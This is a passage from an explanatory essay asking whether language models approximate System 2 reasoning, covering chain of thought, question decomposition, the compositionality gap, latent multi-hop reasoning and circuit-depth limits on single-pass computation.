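# Can language models approximate System 2 reasoning by breaking problems into sub-questions?

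## What would it take for a language model to approximate System 2?

System 1 and System 2 are psychologists' names for two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, and people use it to complete the phrase "bread and ..." or answer 2 + 2. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it to fill out a tax form or check a long argument. AI researchers have borrowed the terms to describe large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can answer many questions immediately, which resembles System 1. One proposal for bringing it closer to System 2 is to break a hard problem into sub-questions, have the model answer each one, and combine the answers. Whether that could work depends partly on how one defines System 2.

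### Fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral names for a distinction that several branches of psychology had already drawn under other names. Daniel Kahneman made them famous with his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from that book, he credits the terms to Stanovich and his collaborator Richard West and illustrates slow thinking with the problem 17 × 24. Most people see at a glance that this is a multiplication problem and that 123 and 12,609 are implausible answers, but the exact answer does not come to mind. To get it, they have to recall the procedure they learned at school and work through it, remembering 340 (17 × 20) while they compute 68 (17 × 4), then adding the two to get 408.

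Speed is the obvious difference between the two kinds of thinking, but it makes a poor definition. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define slow thinking by its dependence on working memory, the limited store in which a person keeps material in mind while operating on it. Fast thinking makes hardly any demand on that store. Slowness, consciousness and rule-following often go along with the use of working memory, but Evans and Stanovich treat them as correlates that can come apart from it. They also tie slow thinking to hypothetical reasoning, in which a person works through an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. Some of their evidence comes from experiments that hurry people or load their working memory with a second task. In both conditions people lean more on whether a conclusion is believable and less on whether it follows.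 (The two authors have since given up the "System" labels for "Type 1" and "Type 2", and other psychologists doubt that there are two distinct kinds of thinking at all.)

On this account, fast thinking supplies a default answer, and slow thinking may change it. Sotala, in *Dual Process Theory (System 1 & System 2)*, points out that slow thinking corrects a bias only when people know the fast answer is unreliable and have a rule for correcting it.

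The memory definition is more useful for machines than one based on speed, since a computer can produce a page of careful working in less time than a person needs to read the question. It also suggests a way to build something like System 2. Another of Sotala's essays is titled *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. If that description is roughly right, a system that is already good at fast steps might need only a place to keep intermediate results and a way to choose the next step.

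### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "highest" into "high" and "est". From the tokens so far, the model's neural network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is a forward pass, so an answer of T tokens takes T passes. If x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

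p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Every factor after the first depends on the question and on what the model has already written. A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output, and this text has a maximum length. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model retains nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages.

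An intermediate result exists only in the network's internal activity until the language model writes it down. It then stays in the context, where the model can use it to generate every later token. The context can therefore do part of what working memory does for a person.

Three ways of getting an answer from a language model differ in how much they use written intermediate steps. In a single pass, the model writes only the answer. (The name is loose, because a long answer takes several forward passes.) In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. This began as a way of prompting. In 2022, Wei and colleagues put worked examples into the prompt, and accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, rose from 16% to 47%, according to van Duijn and colleagues. A reasoning model doesn't depend on such a prompt, because its developers have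 trained it to write long reasoning before it answers. They do this mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training process makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples of reasoning models.

Not all writers use the borrowed terms in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls language models in general "System 2 machines" because they generate text sequentially. That is too broad under the working-memory definition, which requires a model to store an intermediate result and then use it. A model that spells out a long place name in several tokens works sequentially without doing this.

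### One question, three treatments

To answer "Where was the author of *The Hobbit* born?", someone who doesn't already remember the answer must identify the author, J. R. R. Tolkien, before they can look up his birthplace, Bloemfontein, in what is now South Africa. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) write questions of this form as g(f(x)), where x is the book's title, f maps a book to its author, and g maps an author to a birthplace. Their version of the question asks for the author's birth year instead.

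Suppose first that the model must answer immediately, so its next words have to be "Bloemfontein". It may identify Tolkien without writing his name, or it may skip that step. The book, its author and his birthplace often appear together in text, so training could have left a direct association between the title and the town. Khandelwal and Pavlick found both patterns when they examined the internal states of a small Llama model on questions it answered correctly. Some kinds of question left a clear trace of the intermediate result, while others left none that they could detect.

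Such shortcuts make it hard to tell how many reasoning steps a model can do in a single pass. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tried to rule them out by combining unrelated facts, such as by asking who won a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus an element's atomic number. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. No model tested did much better than chance on four steps. Greenblatt had added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question as filler for Gemini, and without them it scored 46% and 18%. So extra tokens can help even when they carry no content, presumably because they let the network do more computation.

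A model can name Tolkien as the author and give his birthplace, yet still get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap in 2022. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly.

With a chain of thought, the model first writes something like "*The Hobbit* is by J. R. R. Tolkien. Tolkien was born in Bloemfontein" and then gives its answer. When it names the town, the author's name is already in the context, so it only has to answer a one-step question. But it still writes the steps and the answer in one stretch of text, with the original question in the context throughout.

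The remaining treatment is decomposition, which means splitting a problem into sub-questions or sub-tasks and combining their answers. A model can do this inside a single context by writing each sub-question followed by its answer. In factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a separate call that does not include the original question. This requires a wrapper, a program around the model that selects the input for each call and passes results between calls. (Van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness.) *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that would handle the Tolkien question as follows.

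1. A call that contains the original question produces a list of sub-questions: "Who wrote *The Hobbit*?" and "Where was the person in answer 1 born?"
2. The wrapper sends "Who wrote *The Hobbit*?" to the model in a fresh context and gets back "J. R. R. Tolkien".
3. The model receives that answer and rewrites the list, so that the remaining entry becomes "Where was J. R. R. Tolkien born?" The wrapper sends this in another fresh context and gets back "Bloemfontein".
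4. A last call receives the original question together with both sub-questions and their answers, and produces the final answer.

The model may repeat the middle part of this loop several times, until it signals that it has enough information. Answering sub-questions in separate contexts can keep the user's suggestions from influencing the answers. If the user had added "I think it was Oxford", the call about Tolkien's birthplace would not include that suggestion, so only the last call could be swayed by it. The drawback is that each sub-question has to make sense on its own. "Where was he born?" is useless in a context that does not say who "he" is, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to revise their prompts because their model sometimes wrote sub-questions that could not stand alone.

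### Planning and execution

For a question about Tolkien, the right sub-questions are obvious. On larger problems, a system can fail at planning, which means deciding which steps to take and in what order, or at execution, which means carrying those steps out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of booking a flight. One plan is to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews of every flight, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. A traveller with this plan may still misread a departure time on the thirtieth flight, which is a failure of execution. Another traveller may read every figure correctly but end up paying a large baggage fee because their plan didn't include checking the allowance, which is a failure of planning.

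Arithmetic shows the difference between knowing a plan and carrying it out even more clearly, because people learn the plan in school. Most adults can describe long division, yet many would make a mistake calculating 12,345 ÷ 42. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar "knowing-doing gap" in language models, which can write out a correct algorithm for a task and then fail to follow it.

The distinction also affects how much of a system's success we can credit to the model. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, uses its title phrase for splitting reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, and calls the programs that describe the split "recipes". If a person wrote the recipe, that person did the planning and the model only carried it out. The system might still be very useful, but its success would be little evidence of whether the model can find a good way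 to break down a problem that nobody has already broken down.

### Four tests

Kahneman writes that System 2 builds thoughts in ordered steps and increases its effort when an error is about to happen, but that it is too slow for routine decisions. These features and the working-memory definition suggest four tests of whether a language model approximates System 2, and a model might pass some of them and fail others.

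1. *It solves problems that a single pass cannot.* The comparison has to keep the model fixed, because a newer model may do in one pass what an older one could do only in steps. Questions that fall into the compositionality gap are a natural place to look, since there the model has all the pieces and lacks only the combination. The written steps must also do some of the work. Researchers can check this by cutting the reasoning short or planting a mistake in it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the steps.

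2. *It carries out many dependent steps reliably.* Steps are dependent when each needs the result of the one before. Step accuracy is the probability that a model performs one step correctly. If that probability is a constant p, errors at different steps are independent and the model never repairs a mistake, then the chance of getting through t steps without error is pᵗ. Horizon length is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a stated success rate s, usually 50%, and under the same assumptions it is about ln(s) / ln(p). A step accuracy of 90% gives a horizon of about 7 steps, 99% gives 69, and 99.9% gives 693. Real models need not satisfy the assumptions, but the arithmetic shows why a model that looks nearly perfect on short questions can be hopeless on long ones, and why a small gain in step accuracy can be worth a lot.

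3. *It notices and repairs its errors.* A person who gets 568 for 17 × 24 may sense that something is off and go back over the working. For a language model the context makes this harder as well as easier, because it preserves wrong intermediate results as faithfully as right ones. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains errors of its own. Where the correction comes from matters too. If an outside program recomputes a sum and sends back an error message, the combined system has repaired the mistake, but the model did not notice it unaided.

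4. *It judges when deliberation is worth the cost.* Kahneman's advice to people is to learn to recognise the situations in which mistakes are likely, and to try harder when the stakes are high. Deliberation costs a machine time and money. Roitman estimates that a language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds over a simple decision, such as whether an email is spam, where a specialised model needs 10 to 70 milliseconds, and that the language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much. A system that sends every question through ten calls would fail this test even if all its answers were right. So would one that answers at once whenever a fast answer is available, including the cases where that answer is tempting and wrong. And if a programmer has fixed in advance which questions get the slow treatment, the judgement belongs to the programmer.

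## How well does the comparison with human thinking hold?

In December 2019, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In his slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, he divided mental work into two columns. System 1, which he labelled "Current DL", was intuitive, fast, unconscious, non-linguistic and habitual. System 2, which he labelled "Future DL", was slow, sequential, conscious and linguistic, and included planning and reasoning. He asked whether bigger datasets, models and computers would be enough to get from the first to the second. In the abstract on the NeurIPS website, he looked to new network designs and training methods.

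Researchers first applied the term System 2 to something less ambitious, an ordinary language model writing out its steps. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, described the production of each word as an automatic, System 1 process. But they argued that a model can use its context as people use a notepad, because it re-reads its own text before every new word. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, instead matched language models with human intuition and instinct, and argued that controlled, rule-governed thinking would need symbolic components alongside them. Part of his evidence was a 2023 assessment that GPT-4 could do "fast" but not "slow" thinking, which predates reasoning models. Once reasoning models appeared, researchers applied the same vocabulary to them. The survey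 *Toward large reasoning models* (2025) describes their further development as improving "slow thinking". Within about six years, the term had shifted from networks that nobody had yet built to a way of prompting existing ones, and then to a class of products.

### Trick questions

Psychologists use cognitive reflection tests to identify people who answer too fast. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new problems of this kind, because the familiar ones were probably in the models' training data. They tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4.

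The smallest models gave evasive or garbled answers. Larger ones could parse the questions well enough to give the tempting wrong answers, and GPT-3-davinci-003, a capable model from just before ChatGPT, gave them more often than people did.

| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
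| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

The algebra instruction gives the study's clearest evidence that written steps affect the model's answers, because the same model was tested with and without it. With the instruction, the tempting wrong answers became much rarer, but other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43% because the model often chose a poor strategy or carried it out badly.

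ChatGPT-4's results show why these tests can't detect deliberation in a model. It normally wrote out its reasoning, but it still got 88% right when Hagendorff and colleagues told it not to. They conclude that it had good intuitions for such problems, as a practised person might. They produced something similar in the older GPT-3-davinci-003 by putting solved examples in the prompt. With seven examples, its score on problems about doubling rose from 12% to 92%. The answer to these problems is always the total time minus one unit, so a model could learn to subtract one without understanding exponential growth.

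The pattern repeated on 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in 72% of these, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly. Telling the older model to check the question for invalid assumptions raised its share of correct answers from 18% to 54%.

### Making models faster or slower

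In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how changing a model's style of thinking affects its answers. They collected 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one. They trained two small models, from the Llama and Mistral families, to prefer one kind of answer or the other, and measured accuracy on ten sets of reasoning problems.

Training Llama towards System 2 answers improved its accuracy on all six arithmetic collections, in one case by almost 8 percentage points. Training towards System 1 mostly lowered it, in one case from 91% to 77%. Ziabari and colleagues report the opposite pattern on common-sense questions and conclude that System 1 models excel at them. But System 1 training never raised Llama's accuracy on these questions by more than 1.4 points. System 2 training had a larger effect on one common-sense collection,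 cutting accuracy from 68% to 61%, but a second training method left that score almost unchanged.

It is also unclear how closely the two kinds of answer match the two kinds of thinking. One question is whether you find it hard to move away from the first travel deal you see. The System 1 answer describes comparing everything with that deal, and the System 2 answer describes the value of looking at more options. Both kinds of answer average a little over 80 tokens, and neither of these two involves storing an intermediate result and using it. The training examples differ in attitude, so it is interesting that they affected arithmetic at all. They may have made the model more careful without giving it a second way of thinking.

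Reasoning models offer a more direct control, since many have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, used this setting to test a prediction from dual-process theory. They built a simulated online grocery and had language-model agents use a web browser to choose one of two products in each of six categories. Some agents saw one product already selected, and others saw one marked as having the highest customer satisfaction. A preselected option is supposed to influence people automatically, because accepting it takes no thought, while a recommendation influences them only if they process it. More reasoning should therefore weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen the effect of the recommendation.

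This happened, on average, across 3,600 agents running on six models. Without any nudge, agents chose the target product about half the time, by design. They kept a preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with high reasoning. For a recommended product, the share rose from 96% to 98%. The models differed widely. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share of preselected products kept fell from 84% to 48%, which is about chance.

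Halimeh and colleagues made both predictions in advance, which counts in the theory's favour. They treat the recommendation's increased influence as a growing vulnerability, but it could also be a sensible response, since a user who has stated no preference might well want the product that satisfied the most customers. A simpler hypothesis would also predict both results: a model that reasons more gives more weight to the information on the page and less to its initial state. In the human experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted, a person's inclination towards effortful thinking made only a weak and inconsistent difference. The agents fitted the dual-process prediction better than the people had, although switching on a model's reasoning differs from comparing people with different thinking habits.

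### Thinking time

The most direct comparison is between the length of a model's reasoning and the time people need for the same problems. De Varda and colleagues compared the two across seven kinds of problem in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They counted tokens instead of seconds because a model's speed depends heavily on its hardware, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and puzzles that required inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids took the most.

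In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) compare the number of tokens used by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with human response time. The average correlation within a single kind of problem was 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across kinds of problem it was 0.97, though that figure is based on only seven averages.

A correlation like this could arise even if the reasoning contributed nothing to the answer. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much reasoning OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the tasks, including none at all. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They suggest that models learn to write more about harder problems because the demonstrations for those problems are longer in their training data.

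Some evidence suggests that copying long demonstrations is not enough to explain the match with human times. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which student models learned to imitate the written reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher's average correlation with human times was 0.64, but the students' was only 0.34. If copying were enough, the students' correlation should have been closer to the teacher's. Hu and Wang also compared easier and harder arithmetic, such as sums without and with carrying, and found that models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

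Their main experiment is less informative. They ran two models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that the match with human times stayed the same. But they had recognised that this result would mean little if the effort setting didn't change how much the models wrote, and on arithmetic it hardly did.

Later studies suggest that the match depends on the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined how people and models infer a likely explanation. It found a clear correlation between human and model effort for gpt-oss-120b, even after removing the effect of question length, since longer questions take people longer to read. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on made-up words, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the items that took people longer.

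De Varda and colleagues have defended the correlation as evidence that models and people allocate effort in similar ways, without claiming that they follow the same procedure. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar relationship for content moderation decisions and makes the same distinction. The evidence that effort is allocated similarly is fairly good, but it shows little about whether the model's reasoning works like a person's, or whether the model needed that reasoning.

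### Is slow thinking just many fast steps?

One argument for the comparison is that slow thinking consists of fast steps plus storage for their results, as Sotala's phrase "working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning" suggests. Someone working out 17 × 24 immediately recalls facts such as 7 × 4 = 28, but the calculation is slow because it takes many such steps.

One forward pass of a language model sends the text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. A pass, or a short call that returns an immediate answer, therefore seems to correspond to a fast step in human thinking, and the context seems to supply the storage that slow thinking needs. Hagendorff and colleagues take roughly this view when they describe a chain of thought as a System 2 process made from System 1 word production. The correspondence is loose,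 because some recent models can combine two or three facts in a single pass, and a person might need a separate step for each.

The larger gap in the argument concerns control, which means choosing the next step, abandoning an approach that isn't working and stopping when the answer is good enough. GPT-3-davinci-003 had storage and wrote steps on every problem when told to use algebra, yet it got only 28% right. DeepSeek-R1 writes far more, but Marjanovic et al. found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that it tends to keep returning to problem framings it has already explored, which gets in the way of trying new ones. Beyond a certain length, extra reasoning could make its performance worse.

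A defender of the comparison can answer that choosing a step is itself a fast step. An experienced person thinks of splitting 24 into 20 and 4 without deliberating. I see no reason to rule this out for a model.

But the argument then depends on how good those choices are, which the number of steps doesn't measure. In a system with a wrapper, a conventional program outside the model also provides some of the control by fixing the order of the calls. Such a system looks more like Sun's combination of intuition with explicit rules than like fast steps alone.

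People usually get better at a step by practising it, but a model can get worse at it as its own mistakes build up in the context, an effect called self-conditioning.

### Objections to the two systems

The comparison also depends on dual-process theory, which psychologists dispute. The traditional form of the theory groups features into two kinds of thinking, one that is fast, unconscious, associative and evolutionarily old, and another that is slow, conscious, rule-based and recent. *The Unity of Higher Cognition* (Sorensen, 2016) collects cases that combine features of both kinds, which the philosopher Richard Samuels calls the crossover problem. For example, people judge the size of a number written in Arabic numerals automatically, in about 200 milliseconds, though numerals are a recent invention. Some studies also suggest that implicit racial attitudes are unconscious but rule-based.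 A few exceptions would do little harm to the theory, but if such cases are common, you can't infer much about a process's other features from the fact that it is unconscious.

Language models are also hard to classify using the traditional list of System 1 and System 2 traits. Their immediate answers are fast and automatic, like System 1, but are made of language, which Bengio's slides put under System 2.

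Sorensen prefers a single-process theory, in which features such as speed vary along a continuum and can combine freely. Evans and Stanovich reply by narrowing their own theory to the working-memory definition, which mixed cases don't refute. The narrower theory predicts less, because a process that uses working memory no longer has to have the other features on the list. Sun defends a different division, based on how the mind represents and processes information, and also rejects speed as the criterion.

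Another objection is that correct answers often come intuitively. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people judged arguments either by whether the conclusion followed or by whether it was believable. In one experiment, conflict between the two lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points when people judged logic, and by 12 points when they judged believability and could have ignored the logic. Logic apparently affected their judgments even when they weren't trying to use it, which is hard to explain if logical reasoning always comes late, through deliberation. Some defenders of this older view reply that such "logical intuitions" may be responses to surface features that tend to accompany valid arguments.

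*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that several older models, like people, did better at a logic puzzle when its rule was realistic. This human-like bias is weak evidence that a model, which is a single network, contains two systems.

The remaining objection is that something must detect that a fast answer is unreliable before slow thinking can start, and this detection seems to require slow thinking itself. One reply is that fast thinking can produce several competing answers at once, and the resulting uncertainty triggers deliberation. Another is that people deliberate when the expected benefit justifies the time and effort. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied more than 12 million games and found that players, especially stronger ones, thought longer in positions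 where further thought was more useful.

Halimeh and colleagues say that language models do not switch between modes by themselves as people do, because training and settings largely determine how much they reason. In their experiment, the models did not turn reasoning on or off themselves, but the token counts show that a model can vary its effort within one setting. Developers can also train models to choose how long to think. Odd features of a task can affect effort too. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when a shop had preselected an option as when it had not.

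### Predictions and labels

If written steps serve as a model's working memory, removing them should reduce accuracy most on problems that require intermediate results the model cannot recall or compute in one pass. Halimeh and colleagues found something close to this when they asked six models to count letters in words. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with high reasoning, and most of the gain came on invented words, for which the models could not have memorised the answer. This could also explain why removing the reasoning made so little difference to Vankov and colleagues' results, if gpt-oss-120b could already solve most of those problems in one pass.

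The idea of control is also testable, but a correlation with human response times tests it only indirectly. A test closer to the chess study would measure how much additional reasoning improves a model's answer to each question, then check whether the model reasons longer on the questions where that helps most.

Other uses of the terms predict very little. Calling a model's reasoning "conscious" adds no claim that these experiments could test. *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking* likens System 2 in machines to the ability to perform better with more computation at answer time. By that standard, a program that collects a hundred immediate answers and returns the most common one would count as System 2 if this made it more accurate, even though no answer builds on another.

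The "System 2" label can also affect how people judge a system. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) gave participants short descriptions of people who reasoned quickly or slowly. Participants rated the slow reasoners as smarter and more trustworthy, even after the researchers accounted for their past accuracy. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 showed the same preference.

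## Why does a model that can do each step fail at the whole?

When a question falls into the compositionality gap, the model has all the facts it needs but fails to combine them. If this failure comes from how developers train models, better training could make written steps unnecessary, but if it comes from the network's design, some problems will always need them.

### Measuring the gap

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions about where a book's author was born. It also answers two sub-questions for each: who wrote the book, and where that person was born.

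| Sub-questions | Whole question right | Whole question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Only the author right | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Only the birthplace right | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Neither right | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| All questions | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The gap is the share of questions the model gets wrong among those where it gets both sub-questions right, which is 280 / 700, or 40%. The other 270 failures don't count, because the model was missing at least one of the facts. A larger model might know both facts for 900 of the questions and answer 540 of those correctly. It would answer more questions correctly, but its gap would still be 40% (360 / 900).

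The gap differs from a similar measure, which subtracts the success rate on whole questions from the product of the success rates on the steps. This model names the author correctly 85% of the time and the birthplace 80% of the time, so the product is 68%. It gets only 45% of the whole questions right, which is 23 percentage points lower. The product is a reasonable expectation if errors on the two steps are independent and combining the answers adds no errors. But it comes from averages over all the questions, so it can't show whether the model failed on the ones whose parts it knew.

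*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar term, "composition gap", for the share of all tested problems where a model solves every step but fails the whole. In the invented example, this would be 28%. The paper reports that this happened in 33% to 48% of its families of mathematics problems, depending on the model, or 24% to 37% after grading errors were removed. These figures are not comparable with the compositionality gap. In one case, a model solved both intermediate steps of a problem in eight attempts out of eight. When it was given a plan and the correct answers to both steps, it still failed the whole problem all eight times. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, succeeded six times with the same help. Combining the answers can itself be a hard step, and a list of sub-questions may leave it out.

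### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

In 2022, Press and colleagues reported a compositionality gap of about 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The gap did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining them. Later papers have often repeated this finding as a general claim about scale.

The 2025 replication by Khandelwal and Pavlick qualifies that claim. They compared models on four kinds of two-step task, such as giving the birth year of a book's author, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples.

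| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

A network's size is often measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In both the Llama and OLMo families, the gap narrowed considerably with size, but each increase helped less than the one before. The gap was no smaller in the Llama model with 405 billion parameters than in the one with 70 billion. The larger model had also had extra training to follow instructions, so size was not the only difference between them. On this evidence, closing the gap through scale would be expensive.

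The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their smaller gaps are not evidence of better single-pass reasoning. We also can't attribute o4-mini's result entirely to written steps, because the model may differ from GPT-4o in other ways that OpenAI has not published. Both reasoning models still failed on some questions whose parts they could answer.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested a small Llama model on 18 kinds of task, and its gap ranged from 20% to 100%. How often the model got both steps of a task right separately did not predict how often it got the whole task right.

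### Where the second look-up fails

Some correct answers come from shortcuts, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, which rules out such shortcuts altogether. Without writing any steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, though they could succeed when one was real. So how a model learned a fact seems to matter, as well as whether it learned it.

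Experiments on small networks trained from scratch suggest why. In a network that has learned to combine facts, the lower layers identify the intermediate entity, which is Tolkien in our example, and the upper layers use it to retrieve the answer. But a model learns where Tolkien was born mostly from text that contains his name. The first layer receives the name directly, so the lower layers can retrieve his birthplace. In the combined question, the network identifies Tolkien only partway up, after the layers that could have retrieved his birthplace have already run.

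*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment that supports this explanation. In it, Biran and colleagues copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one so that the network could process it again. In the best case, the model then correctly answered 66% of the questions it had previously failed.

Timing is only part of the problem, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network on invented facts. Some facts also appeared in two-step training questions, while others appeared only on their own. The network learned to answer new two-step questions even if it had seen the first fact only on its own, but if it had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed close to chance however long it trained.

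The network had found the intermediate entity by the fifth layer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the entity's representation with one taken from another fact about the same entity, the network still answered correctly. The failure arose in the upper layers, which had not learned to look up facts about an entity. During training on single facts, the lower layers had already retrieved the answer, so the upper layers only had to turn it into an output word.

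One remedy was to send the text through the same four layers twice. This looped network could reuse the look-up that worked for single facts on the second pass, and it could answer two-step questions even when both facts had appeared only on their own in training.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on training, using ordinary English text. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The models could answer 97% of questions about a single fact, such as someone's birthday, but almost none about the birthday of someone's friend.

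Karmim and colleagues then added texts that stated combined facts about some of the people. After training on questions about part of this group, the best model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about the rest. For people who had appeared only in ordinary biographies, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% with all nine versions of the extra texts. The texts that helped left out the friend's name, as the questions do, while texts that included it did not help by themselves. Accuracy on three-step questions did not improve for either group.

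Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about an entity only if it has already seen that entity in combined facts. Venuto and Venuto's results suggest that this is too strong. They gave a small network an extra copy of each fact, with a placeholder in front that moved the fact to the position of the second look-up in a two-step question. The network then learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-step example, and the gap closed. The method still needed two-step examples of other facts, and the placeholder format had to cover both the facts in those examples and the facts outside them. It failed when either requirement was not met.

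Both this experiment and the looped network suggest that the gap on two-step questions comes from training and design and that developers can fix it, at least in small networks with artificial facts. Larger models were probably trained on text that combines many real facts, which may be why they do better.

Prompts that make a model write the intermediate answer can narrow the gap because, once written, Tolkien's name enters the next pass at the bottom layer, where the ordinary look-up can use it.

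### What a single pass cannot do

A two-step question always needs two look-ups, so a network with enough layers and the right training can answer it in one pass. Some other tasks need more steps as the input gets longer. One example is tracking five cups in a row through a list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five. You can find where every cup ends up by writing down their order after each instruction, however long the list is.

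Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network with a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps a model can carry out in a single pass when each step depends on the one before. A longer input gives the network more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this idea into a limit on what any transformer can do without its chain of thought. They treat a single pass as a shallow circuit, which is a network of simple logic gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows. For inputs of length n, they consider all circuits C with depth at most d and size at most nˢ, where d and s are constants. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any of these circuits can reach:

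ceiling = the highest possible value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)],

where x is a randomly drawn input and y(x) is its correct answer. A task is serial if, for long enough inputs, its ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed margin, whatever the choice of d and s.

The cup problem is an extreme case. If every instruction is a rearrangement that an even number of swaps could produce, there are 60 possible final orders, and for long lists the best possible accuracy is no better than guessing among them. He and colleagues take this limit from a 2013 result by Miles and Viola. For circuits of this kind, the result assumes that the standard circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which was widely believed but unproved at the time.

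He and colleagues prove three theorems, which apply to a transformer regardless of its training:

- *Necessity.* Suppose something that doesn't depend on the content of the chain replaces it, such as filler tokens or a repetition of the question. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling.
- *Depth.* No shallow circuit can closely imitate the chain of a model that beats the ceiling. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the circuit's chains must differ from the model's by at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling.
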